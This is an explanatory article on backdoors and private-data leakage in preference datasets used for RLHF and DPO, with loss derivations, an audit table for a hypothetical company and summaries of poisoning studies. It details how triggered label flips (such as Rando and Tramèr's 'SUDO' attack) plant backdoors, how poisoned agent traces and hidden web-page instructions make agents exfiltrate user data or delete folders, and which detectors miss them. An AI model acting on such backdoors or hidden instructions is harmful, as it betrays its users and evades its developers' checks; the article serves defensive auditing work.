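# Backdoors and private-data leakage in the preference datasets used to train AI models

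## What preference data is and what can be hidden in it

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two answers to it, and a label showing which answer somebody preferred. Developers use these comparisons to tune large language models, the programs behind chatbots. After learning from a huge body of general text, a language model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant by tuning it on example answers, which teach the basic format, and on comparisons, which teach qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as tact or the right length.

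Someone who can write or edit a few preference records may plant a behaviour in the model that appears only when a particular word or topic comes up. This is a form of *data poisoning*, which means adding or altering training records to change what a model learns. The records may also contain names, addresses or secrets that people typed in, and the finished model may reveal these to strangers. Both risks depend on which parts of a record the model is trained on, which varies by training method.

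### From one record to a trained model

A *preference pair* is one record with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For example, a prompt might ask how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One answer is ten to twelve minutes, followed by cold water, and the other is only that cooking times vary. A paid worker picks the first, so it becomes the chosen answer and the second becomes the rejected one. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be correct. It only has to be preferred to the other answer, and both may be wrong. Some companies instead ask their users to pick between two replies, and other developers let a second language model decide.

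Training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which teaches the model to reproduce example answers by adjusting its parameters to make each next word more probable. Lambert explains that developers normally mask the prompt, so the model learns to predict only the answer. This means the model mostly isn't trained to reproduce personal details in a prompt unless the answer repeats them. The examples can come from a separate collection or from the chosen answers in preference pairs. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) uses the chosen answers, and in such a set-up the model is trained to reproduce the egg answer word for word.

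The classic recipe then trains a second model on the pairs. This *reward model* usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, with a new final layer that puts out a single number, the answer's score. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other. For a single pair, the loss in Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, amounts to

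$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected answer, and $r(x,y)$ the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $\sigma$ of the score gap is the estimated probability that the worker prefers the chosen answer. Training reduces the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}$, averaged over all pairs. If both egg answers score the same, the estimated probability is 0.5 and the loss for that pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two points. Adding 100 to every score would not change the loss, which depends only on the gap. The label alone determines which answer is $y_c$, and the formula has no term for whether the worker was careful or honest.

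*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) now trains the language model itself to earn high scores. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer of its own, and the reward model scores it. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in most published studies of RLHF poisoning, then shifts the parameters in small steps towards answers that score well. The cycle repeats over many prompts. Its goal is

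$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model being trained, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\max_\pi$ means that training looks for the model that makes the whole expression as large as possible. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from the collection $\mathcal{D}$ and over the answers $y$ that the model writes to them. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from that copy. It averages $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the model's own answers, and it is zero when the two models agree. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly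 training penalizes drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without a penalty the language model may settle on a few high-scoring answers and repeat them.

Their own method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), is a shorter route to the same goal. It needs no separate reward model, and the language model writes no answers during training. The derivation starts from the fact that the best solution of the objective above has a known form: the reference model's probability for an answer, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled so that all probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the score gives

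$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The reward-model loss subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the factor cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

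Each fraction compares an answer's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the frozen reference model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, an update raises the probability of the chosen answer, lowers that of the rejected answer, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

| Stage | What it takes from the preference data | What drives the update |
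|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts and, in some recipes, chosen answers | The words of the example answer |
| Reward model | Prompts, both answers, the label | The gap between two scores |
| PPO | Prompts at most | Scores for answers the model writes itself |
| DPO | Prompts, both answers, the label | The probabilities of both answers |

During PPO, the language model never trains on the dataset's answers, so a planted answer, or one containing somebody's phone number, can affect it at that stage only through the scores. Under DPO, the model trains on both texts directly. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, give this difference as the key intuition for why PPO should put the privacy of preference data at less risk than DPO does. But the separation is easy to lose. If SFT uses the chosen answers, the model trains on them before PPO begins, and many pipelines reuse prompts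 across stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes three datasets: about 13,000 prompts with example answers for SFT, 33,000 with ranked answers for the reward model, and 31,000 without any human labels for PPO. Rando and Tramèr's attack relies instead on the assumption that the reward model's prompts are used again in PPO.

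Training recipes have grown since 2022. Lambert describes Tülu 3, a fully open recipe, as using about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by a short stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines that last method as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed rule, such as a check that the answer to a sum is right. Recipes still use learned scores where no such rule exists. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an eight-stage recipe from Amazon, puts RLHF last because a model can learn to game a learned score more easily than a fixed rule.

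### The HH-RLHF dataset

Many of the experiments on poisoned preference data use the same public dataset, HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic; "HH" stands for "helpful" and "harmless". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was collected. Workers hired through the online marketplaces Mechanical Turk and Upwork chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. Each worker wrote the prompts and, at each turn, picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

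In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or help with writing and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, known as *red-teaming*, workers tried to provoke the model into abusive language or into helping with something like a bank robbery, and at each turn they picked the *more* harmful reply. Bai and colleagues chose this rule so that workers could trick the models as thoroughly as possible. The training data reverses these picks, so the less harmful reply counts as chosen. Harmful prompts are in the dataset by design, since such comparisons are meant to teach a model how to handle them. But each pick also steered the conversation towards more harm. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to let workers steer towards the better reply.

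The data came in three batches. The first contains 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, all from the initial models. The second contains 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons, for which an early reward model picked promising replies from a larger set of candidates, usually sixteen. The third contains 22,000 comparisons, all on helpfulness, from models that the company retrained about once a week. Nearly all the red-teaming data is therefore in the first batch, in the part called *harmless-base*, which Rando and Tramèr poisoned.

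Quality control was light. When Bai and colleagues first reviewed their workforce, roughly twenty workers accounted for about 80% of the data, and they checked how well people wrote but not whether their choices were sound. They left out comparisons with the weakest degree of preference and counted all others equally. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers suspected that the sample was a poor one, but the low agreement still suggests that tampering would be hard to find by reading labels. Honest workers supplied many of the violent prompts and wrong-looking labels in HH-RLHF, so neither is evidence of an attack.

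HH-RLHF remains in use. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) ran its DPO stage on 9,369 safety pairs from it. Chang and colleagues used its prompts for training, but not its answers or labels. They kept 75,815 prompts after removing records with empty or broken replies, and used an outside reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score new answers written by their own model. Flipped labels in the Skywork reward model's training data can directly affect a model trained this way, but flipped labels in HH-RLHF cannot. Anyone auditing such a pipeline therefore has to ask about the reward model's training data, which the developer of the audited model may never have handled.

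### Backdoors, triggers and rates

A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the *trigger*, which can be a word, phrase, format or topic. For example, an attacker might add pairs whose prompts all contain the word "marigold" and whose chosen answers all recommend one brand of saucepan. If the attack works, the trained model recommends that saucepan when a prompt contains "marigold" and answers other prompts normally. Rando and Tramèr list normal behaviour without the trigger among their attacker's goals, because it makes the backdoor hard to notice. Poisoning can also be done without a trigger, but people would soon notice a model that recommended the same saucepan in every conversation.

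The *poisoning rate* is the share of a stated set of records that the attacker controls, so it means little without knowing the set. Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack altered 212 pairs, enough to mislead a reward model. That is 0.5% of harmless-base, but only about 0.13% of the roughly 162,000 comparisons in all three tranches. It also matters whether a record is a ranking or a pair. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, so one dishonest ranking could corrupt up to 36 pairs.

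The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the model recommends the saucepan in response to 80 of 100 prompts containing "marigold", the rate is 80%. Interpreting the rate requires knowing how often the same model recommends the saucepan without the trigger, and how often a clean model recommends it with the trigger. A popular saucepan might appear in a fifth of all answers even without a backdoor. Readers also need to know which model the experimenters tested. A reward model that prefers the wrong answer whenever the trigger is present has learned the backdoor, but the language model trained on its scores may not have.

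### Records that leak

*Memorization* is a model's ability to reproduce particular training records. It can go unnoticed until somebody enters the right prompt. In *extraction*, somebody exploits memorization by querying the model to obtain text from a training record that they did not already have. In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a record and uses the model to work out whether it was in the training data. This reveals no new text, but it can still do harm. For example, if a dataset consists of conversations with a debt-advice service, an attacker who learns that a message is in it also learns that its author sought debt advice.

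Feng and colleagues describe membership inference as a test in which the attacker computes a score from the model's behaviour on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the score exceeds a threshold. The score could be, for example, how much more probable the answer is under this model than under a similar reference model. With preference data, the attacker can test for a prompt together with one of its answers, or for the whole record, including which answer was preferred. The second test reveals a person's judgement as well as the text.

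A leak of the dataset differs from a leak through a model trained on it. Someone who copies the file from a contractor's server gets every record word for word, including rejected answers and any notes on the workers, even if no model exists. A leak through the model requires only the ability to query it, but it reveals partial and often uncertain information, which depends on which texts the training stages used. Access controls protect the file, but deleting the file removes nothing from a model that has already learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced an unrelated meaning of "preference leakage" to the literature on AI judges, where the term refers to a judge model's bias towards models that learned from data generated by the judge itself or by a closely related model.

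## Listing who can alter the data and who can read it

An audit of a preference dataset starts with a table of every party that can read or alter the records. Each row names one party and states what it can read and whether it controls prompts, answers, labels or whole files. Job titles are a poor guide to this access, because one annotator may only pick between finished answers while another also writes the prompts.

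Someone who controls only the labels can only reverse preferences between existing answers, though that may be enough to change what a reward model learns. Someone who also writes the prompts can add a trigger. In the saucepan example, that person could put "marigold" into the prompts but would still need one of the two answers to recommend the saucepan. Someone who also controls the answers could write that recommendation. Someone who controls the file can do all of this, and can also add, delete or duplicate records after the annotators and checkers have finished.

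Read access needs its own column because a party that can't alter the data may still be able to copy all of it. It also helps to note how many records each party can alter, since a dishonest annotator who handled ten thousand pairs is more dangerous than one who handled ten.

### Annotators and labelling companies

The twenty or so busiest workers on HH-RLHF each supplied about 4% of the data on average, including both prompts and labels. Rando and Tramèr misled a reward model by corrupting only 0.5% of one part of that dataset, so a single busy worker had more than enough access for such an attack. This is not evidence that any worker was dishonest. Workers who write example answers for SFT have even more control.

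A labelling company usually hires the annotators, assigns the tasks and merges the results into the file the client receives. It can therefore alter anything in that file, even if the client pays only for labels. It can also read the client's prompts and instructions, any answers from an unreleased model, and its workers' names and payment details. If it passes work to subcontractors, each of them needs a row too.

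An intruder who steals an account at such a company gains whatever access that account had. An auditor should ask the company about past breaches and accidental exposures, including which folders the outsider could open each time, for how long, and whether the outsider could change files or only copy them. Copying harms the people whose details are in the records. If the outsider could also change files before delivery, the buyer has to treat the dataset as untrusted.

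### Public datasets and the software around them

Anyone can read a dataset on a public hub such as Hugging Face, and copies remain in circulation after the uploader deletes a record. The uploader can alter any part of the file or replace it later, as can anyone who gets the uploader's password. The table should therefore give the exact version that the developer downloaded, so that screeners can check the file against it.

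Developers download such data to improve their models, and a poisoned file can still do that. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built datasets that plant a backdoor while raising a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on three tasks: answering multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of tweets, and answering harmless questions on sensitive subjects. In the tweet task, for example, the trigger was any text about AI, and the planted behaviour was to label that text negative.

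The experiments used five arrangements for each task and model. In the simplest, the attacker supplies training data and leaves the benchmark alone. In another, the attacker controls both the training data and the benchmark. The other three start with poisoned test questions. The developer trains on these directly, on versions rewritten by a language model, or on only the rewritten versions that don't closely resemble the originals.

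All 30 combinations raised the benchmark score, and the attack succeeded on 82% to 100% of new triggered inputs. Poisoned examples made up 2% to 10% of the data, depending on the task. The results with an untouched benchmark matter most to someone choosing a public dataset. In those results, scores rose by 2 to 37 percentage points and the attack succeeded at least 92% of the time. Some of the larger gains in the other arrangements mean little, since a model trained on the test questions will score close to 100% on them. Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once, and their main results give the success rates after training but not before.

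Two existing filters did badly on this data. One flags inputs to which a language model assigns low probability, on the theory that a trigger makes text look odd. With false alarms limited to 5%, it flagged 2.8% of the poisoned multiple-choice questions and none of the poisoned examples in the other two tasks. The other filter flags examples whose answers the model still predicts poorly after training on the poisoned data. It ranked nearly all the poisoned examples as less suspicious than the clean ones. The poisoned examples were unusually easy to predict, so Wu and colleagues suggest that flagging the most predictable examples instead may help. Rewriting the multiple-choice questions removed triggers made of rare words but preserved those that depended on the topic or the answer format, so a rewritten dataset still needs a row for whoever wrote the original.

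These results are for SFT, and DPO's were much lower. Wu and colleagues used DPO to train two more models on pairs from HH-RLHF, 10% of which carried a planted preference for negative remarks about AI when the subject came up. On new prompts about AI, the success rate rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Both models had learned the preference. After training, they gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs. But DPO rewards only the gap between those two answers, so both can remain less likely than a third, ordinary answer.

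This offers only limited reassurance to a buyer of preference pairs. The SFT and DPO experiments used different models and tasks, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the training method alone. The DPO runs also started from SFT models without the backdoor. A developer who first uses the chosen answers of poisoned pairs for SFT may see results closer to the higher figures.

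Wu and colleagues poisoned their own data in a laboratory, but attacks on the software that handles data also happen in practice. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two releases of a Microsoft software package on PyPI, a public repository of Python code, contained a program that stole access tokens for Azure and GitHub services as soon as Python started. The attackers altered code rather than training data, but if a company keeps its datasets in Azure storage, a stolen token with write access could let attackers alter those too. The table should therefore include automated jobs and service accounts as well as people.

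### Users who rate answers

Some companies tune their models on ratings from ordinary users, who write the prompts and rate the answers but cannot write the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that this limit gives only partial protection. The attacker writes a prompt that leads the model to produce either a true statement or a false one, more or less at random, and gives a thumbs-up only when the false one appears. The training data then contains the answer the attacker wanted, although the model wrote it.

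In the main experiment, the attacker could not write the answers directly and tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-7B-beta, treat an invented animal as real. The training set had 2,000 records, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from an ordinary public dataset. The researchers trained the model with KTO, a method related to DPO that uses single answers marked good or bad. They then asked it a two-option question about the animal, without the attacker's instructions. The model chose the false option 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. The figure was 65% when the attacker's prompts had also included the question itself, and 97% when the attacker could write the answers directly.

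Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the effect, however. When the model had to answer in its own words, it went back to its earlier answers about the invented animal and the false financial news. This happened with training sets of up to 5,000 records, even when 40% of the records were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 records, half of them poisoned, 16% of answers contained false statements. By contrast, with only 200 poisoned records among 2,000, the model wrote an insecure code pattern in 60% of its programming solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already tends to do than to overturn what it knows.

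They also repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO and reported rates of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in free answers. They call this comparable to the KTO result, which is hard to accept because the KTO rates were 51% and 65%. These results and the DPO figures from Wu and colleagues suggest that planted preferences often don't carry over to what a DPO-trained model writes, though both experiments were small.

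Many honest ratings did not cancel out the poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned records about financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. The row for users should therefore show how many ratings one account can contribute and how easily one person can open several accounts. A live service might be harder to attack, because the researchers built the feedback records themselves and did not attack a company's rating system. A company may also discard many ratings or limit how many it accepts from one person.

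### AI systems and recorded agent sessions

An AI system that writes answers or picks the preferred one has the same kind of control over the data as a person doing that job, so it needs its own row. Whoever trained the system, such as the makers of the outside reward model in Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe, also needs a row. If another company runs the system, that company can also read every record the system receives.

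More parties can affect the training data for *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Developers often train a smaller agent on recordings of a stronger "teacher" agent. Each recording, or *trace*, lists what the teacher saw and did. The owner of a web page that the teacher visits can therefore affect the training data without access to the dataset.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, compared this route with two others on τ-Bench (simulated customer-service tasks) and WebArena (tasks on websites). The planted behaviour was always to send a user's information, or a description of the user's task, to an outside server.

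The first route is to supply poisoned traces directly. On τ-Bench, adding 100 of them to about 4,000 clean ones gave an attack success rate of 97%. With 80 the rate was 1%, and with 40 it was zero. Because the rate rises so sharply between 80 and 100 traces, an auditor who slightly underestimates how many traces a supplier can add could badly underestimate the risk. On WebArena, 454 poisoned samples, equal to 1% of the clean set, gave a success rate of 99%. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

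The second route is to publish a base model that already contains the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues trained such models further on thousands of clean samples, and the backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena. The supplier of the base model therefore belongs in the table even though it supplies no data.

The third route is a poisoned web page or tool. The researchers hid instructions where the teacher agent would read them, and the teacher sometimes followed them. Its traces were then used to train a smaller agent, with poisoned traces making up 5% of the training data on τ-Bench and 2.3% on WebArena. The poisoned WebArena traces had first passed two rounds of checks by other language models, which looked for sensible, well-executed tasks. After training, the smaller agent followed the hidden instructions 100% of the time on τ-Bench and 92% on WebArena,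 compared with 17% and 41% for a copy that had not been trained on any traces. Because that copy had not been trained on clean traces either, some of the rise may simply reflect the trained agent being better at using tools.

Good performance did not show that the training data was clean. On τ-Bench, the agent trained in the poisoned environment completed 44% of its tasks, up from 23% before training. Boisvert and colleagues screened the traces with four safety models, none of which caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned data. AprielGuard caught 69% of the traces from poisoned web pages with no false alarms, but it missed more than 225, the number that had been enough to produce some successful attacks in the direct test. On τ-Bench, the best detection rate was 21%, and the model that achieved it also flagged half of the harmless traces because they contained addresses and card numbers.

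Checks on the finished agents were just as uneven. A method that looks for unusual activity inside the model flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. GPT-5 mini, judging the agent's actions, caught every attack on WebArena but none on τ-Bench.

A backdoor that works on familiar tasks may fail elsewhere. In *Kerkoporta*, a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in coding agents that made them run harmful commands, such as deleting the user's working folder. The attacker in this study trains the whole model and publishes it. The researchers tested the backdoored model on tasks like those in training and on five well-known software projects that were not in the training data.

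| Poisoned traces, relative to the number of clean ones | Attack success on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | 0% |
| 25% | 33–63% |
| 50% | 84–95% |

On familiar tasks, the success rate was already between 86% and 100% at the two higher settings. Boisvert and colleagues tested their agents on new tasks from the same benchmark, which may partly explain why they needed only a few per cent. An outside contributor could rarely supply a quarter or half as many traces as the rest of the dataset contains, but the publisher of a whole model could. The backdoor also survived a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. For the smaller of the two models, the backdoor's success rate went from 95% to 96%, while the agent regained most or all of its lost coding ability.

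The poisoned traces contained written reasoning in which the agent openly noted the trigger and the planned action. An auditor who reads the reasoning as well as the final actions can see this evidence, so a supplier who withholds the reasoning also withholds the evidence. When Syros and colleagues removed the reasoning, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. Microsoft has warned customers about this risk on its security blog, where *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and models can lead to malicious commands on a user's machine.

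### A filled-in example

Suppose a company called Brindle makes a chatbot that gives home-repair advice, and trains it on 100,000 preference pairs. Brindle bought 20,000 from a labelling company, downloaded 70,000 from a public hub, and collected 10,000 by asking users to pick between two replies. The chatbot wrote the answers in the bought and user-rated pairs, and an AI judge labelled the public pairs.

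| Party | Prompts | Answers | Labels | Whole file | Pairs it can alter | What it can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | Yes | No | Yes | No | Up to 1,000 | Own tasks and the instructions |
| Labelling company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20,000 | All bought pairs, Brindle's instructions, worker records |
| Uploader of the public dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 70,000 | The public file |
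| Writers of the public prompts | Yes | No | No | No | Unknown | The public file |
| Maker of the AI judge | No | No | Yes | No | 70,000 | The public file |
| Operator of the hub | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 70,000 | The public file and Brindle's download history |
| Supplier of the chatbot's base model | No | Indirectly | No | No | 30,000 | Only the public file, since Brindle runs the model itself |
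| One user account | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | No | Up to 50 | Own conversations |
| Brindle's engineers and automated jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100,000 | Everything, including user account details |

The effect of altering a given number of pairs depends on which data each training stage uses. One annotator can alter 1% of all the pairs but 5% of the bought ones, and 5% is the relevant figure if Brindle trains its reward model on the bought pairs alone. A user account can alter at most 50 pairs, but somebody with twenty accounts can alter as many as that annotator.

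Brindle has a contract with the labelling company and can ask it questions. It has no contract with the uploader or the maker of the AI judge, each of whom could have altered labels in 70% of the training data. For the unknown entry, Brindle should assume that one person could have written all 70,000 prompts until the uploader shows otherwise. If nobody can say where those prompts came from, Brindle can reduce its risk by using fewer of the downloaded pairs.

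## How a flipped preference becomes a backdoor

The annotator in Brindle's table can alter 1,000 of the company's 100,000 pairs. Honest workers probably mislabel far more than 1% of pairs. Whether training absorbs the damage from the altered pairs depends on where the false labels fall. If they are scattered across the dataset, honest records on the same subjects outnumber them, but almost no honest record contradicts them if they all fall on prompts containing "marigold", a word that customers asking about home repairs hardly ever use.

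### A worked example

Suppose each of Brindle's pairs has one harmless answer, which tells the customer to switch off the power before opening a socket, and one harmful answer, which leaves that out. Let $d$ be the reward model's score for the harmless answer minus its score for the harmful one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a worker prefers the harmless answer with probability $\sigma(d)$. If the labels favour the harmless answer in a share $p$ of the pairs, the average loss is

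$$-p\,\log\sigma(d)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-d)$$

and it is smallest when $d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the *log-odds* of $p$. Honest workers sometimes pick the harmful answer, perhaps because it is shorter. If 75% of the labels favour the harmless one, the best gap is $\log 3$, or 1.10.

If careless workers reverse 500 of the 100,000 labels at random, about 375 of these errors turn a harmless choice into a harmful one, and about 125 do the opposite. The share of labels favouring the harmless answer falls from 75% to 74.75%, and the gap from 1.10 to 1.09. Even an attacker who reversed 500 labels that all favoured the harmless answer would lower the gap only to 1.07.

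An attacker does much better by putting a trigger, "marigold", into 500 prompts and labelling the harmful answer as preferred in 95% of them. The other 5% allow for slips and corrections. The reward model can now fit prompts with and without the trigger separately. Its gap is $a+bt$, where $t$ is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The clean pairs still set $a$ to 1.10. The best gap for the triggered pairs is $\log(0.05/0.95)$, or −2.94, so $b$ is −4.04. The reward model now gives the harmful answer a much higher score than the alternative whenever "marigold" appears, and behaves as before on all other prompts.

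The number of clean pairs has no effect on this result. The derivative of the total loss with respect to $b$ shows why:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b}=\sum_{i\,:\,t_i=1}\big(\sigma(a+b)-y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the label on pair $i$ favours the harmless answer and 0 if it favours the harmful one. The sum runs only over triggered pairs, since $t$ is zero for all the others. Adding ten million clean pairs would make the estimate of $a$ more precise but leave the triggered gap at −2.94.

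Reversing one label changes its term in this sum by exactly 1, whatever the model has learned. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved a similar result for DPO in a simplified setting, where an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Each flip shifts the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, by a constant amount that depends on how the two answers' features differ, so flips on records with a common feature add up, while scattered flips largely cancel. In a real language model, the shift also depends on the current parameters, which makes a flip's effect harder to predict.

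This assumes that honest prompts don't contain the trigger. Suppose "marigold" also appears in 1,500 honest prompts, perhaps because some Brindle customers paint their kitchens that colour. Of the 2,000 pairs with the word, 57.5% then favour the harmless answer and the gap is 0.30, so the attack has weakened the preference but not reversed it. An auditor who suspects a particular word should therefore count how many trustworthy records contain it.

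The example also assumes that the model has a spare parameter, $b$, for the trigger. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, studied when this holds for programs that sort inputs into two classes. They proved that a backdoor can succeed in a linear classifier if the trigger changes a feature unused in clean data. The classifier then learns the correct rule for ordinary inputs and the attacker's rule for inputs containing the trigger. The attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples, but these can be a vanishingly small share of the training set. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) similarly concludes that the best trigger for an attacker moves an input to where clean data thin out fastest. Large language models have plenty of spare parameters, and an attacker can easily find an unusual word to use as the trigger.

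### Regularization and short training

*Regularization* adds a penalty to the loss that discourages large parameter values. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}b^2$ in the worked example, it is no longer enough for the triggered pairs to be unopposed. They must also outweigh the penalty, so their number starts to matter. The table shows the triggered gap for $\lambda=10$, with the penalty added to the total loss over 100,000 pairs.

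| Triggered pairs | Gap without the penalty | Gap with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.94 | 0.78 |
| 50 | −2.94 | −0.52 |
| 500 | −2.94 | −2.06 |

With the penalty, five triggered pairs are too few to reverse the preference, but fifty are enough. If the developer averages the loss over the dataset and keeps the penalty fixed, the result depends on the *share* of triggered pairs. At the matching penalty strength, 500 triggered pairs in a million give the same −0.52 as 50 in 100,000. In that case clean data dilute the attack, but only because of the penalty.

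Manoj and Blum found that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier with limited weights can't perfectly fit a sufficiently poisoned training set, so the remaining training error is a warning of poisoning. This test works only if the classifier can fit clean data perfectly, which it never can with preference data because honest workers disagree. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) reports that in regularized linear models, making a trigger stronger helps the attacker only up to a point.

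Short training also weakens a backdoor. Suppose the reward model has already learned the clean gap of 1.10, and each triggered pair then moves $b$ by 0.01 times its term in the sum above. One pass through the 500 triggered pairs brings the triggered gap to about −1.0, and a second to about −1.7, still well short of −2.94. Extra clean pairs make each pass longer but don't change these figures. If the developer instead stops after a fixed number of steps, extra clean pairs weaken the backdoor, because the model trains on fewer triggered pairs.

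### Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models

Rando and Tramèr ran the first experiment on this kind of backdoor in RLHF. Their attacker is an annotator who writes prompts asking for something harmful and ends each with a secret word, "SUDO" in most of the experiments. The unaligned model produces two answers to each prompt, and the attacker marks the more harmful one as better. The attacker can't write the answers or set the scores during PPO. The aim is a *universal* backdoor, which would make the finished model comply with any harmful request that contains the word, including those on subjects the attacker never wrote about.

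Rando and Tramèr simulated this attacker by taking random records from harmless-base, adding the trigger to the end of each prompt and swapping the chosen and rejected answers. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model with SFT on the chosen answers, including the poisoned ones, and then turned copies into reward models. They report that the attack also works when the SFT data is clean.

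The table shows how often each reward model gave a higher score to the answer the original worker preferred. Each test set had about 2,200 conversations, and the two sets differed only in the trigger.

| Poisoned share of harmless-base | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
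| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Accuracy without the trigger barely moved, even with a tenth of the data poisoned, so a developer who checks the reward model on ordinary conversations would notice nothing. With the trigger, poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to bring accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy hardly fell further beyond 5%, but even a complete attack wouldn't bring it to zero. A reward model that agrees with the workers 73% of the time would agree with them 27% of the time if it reversed every judgement, which is almost exactly the figure in the last row for the 7B model.

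The gap between the scores also widened as the poisoning rate rose. With the trigger added, the reward model most clearly favoured the harmful answer in the conversations where it had most clearly favoured the harmless one. The size of the gap affects the next stage, because PPO trains on the scores themselves and not only on which answer scored higher.

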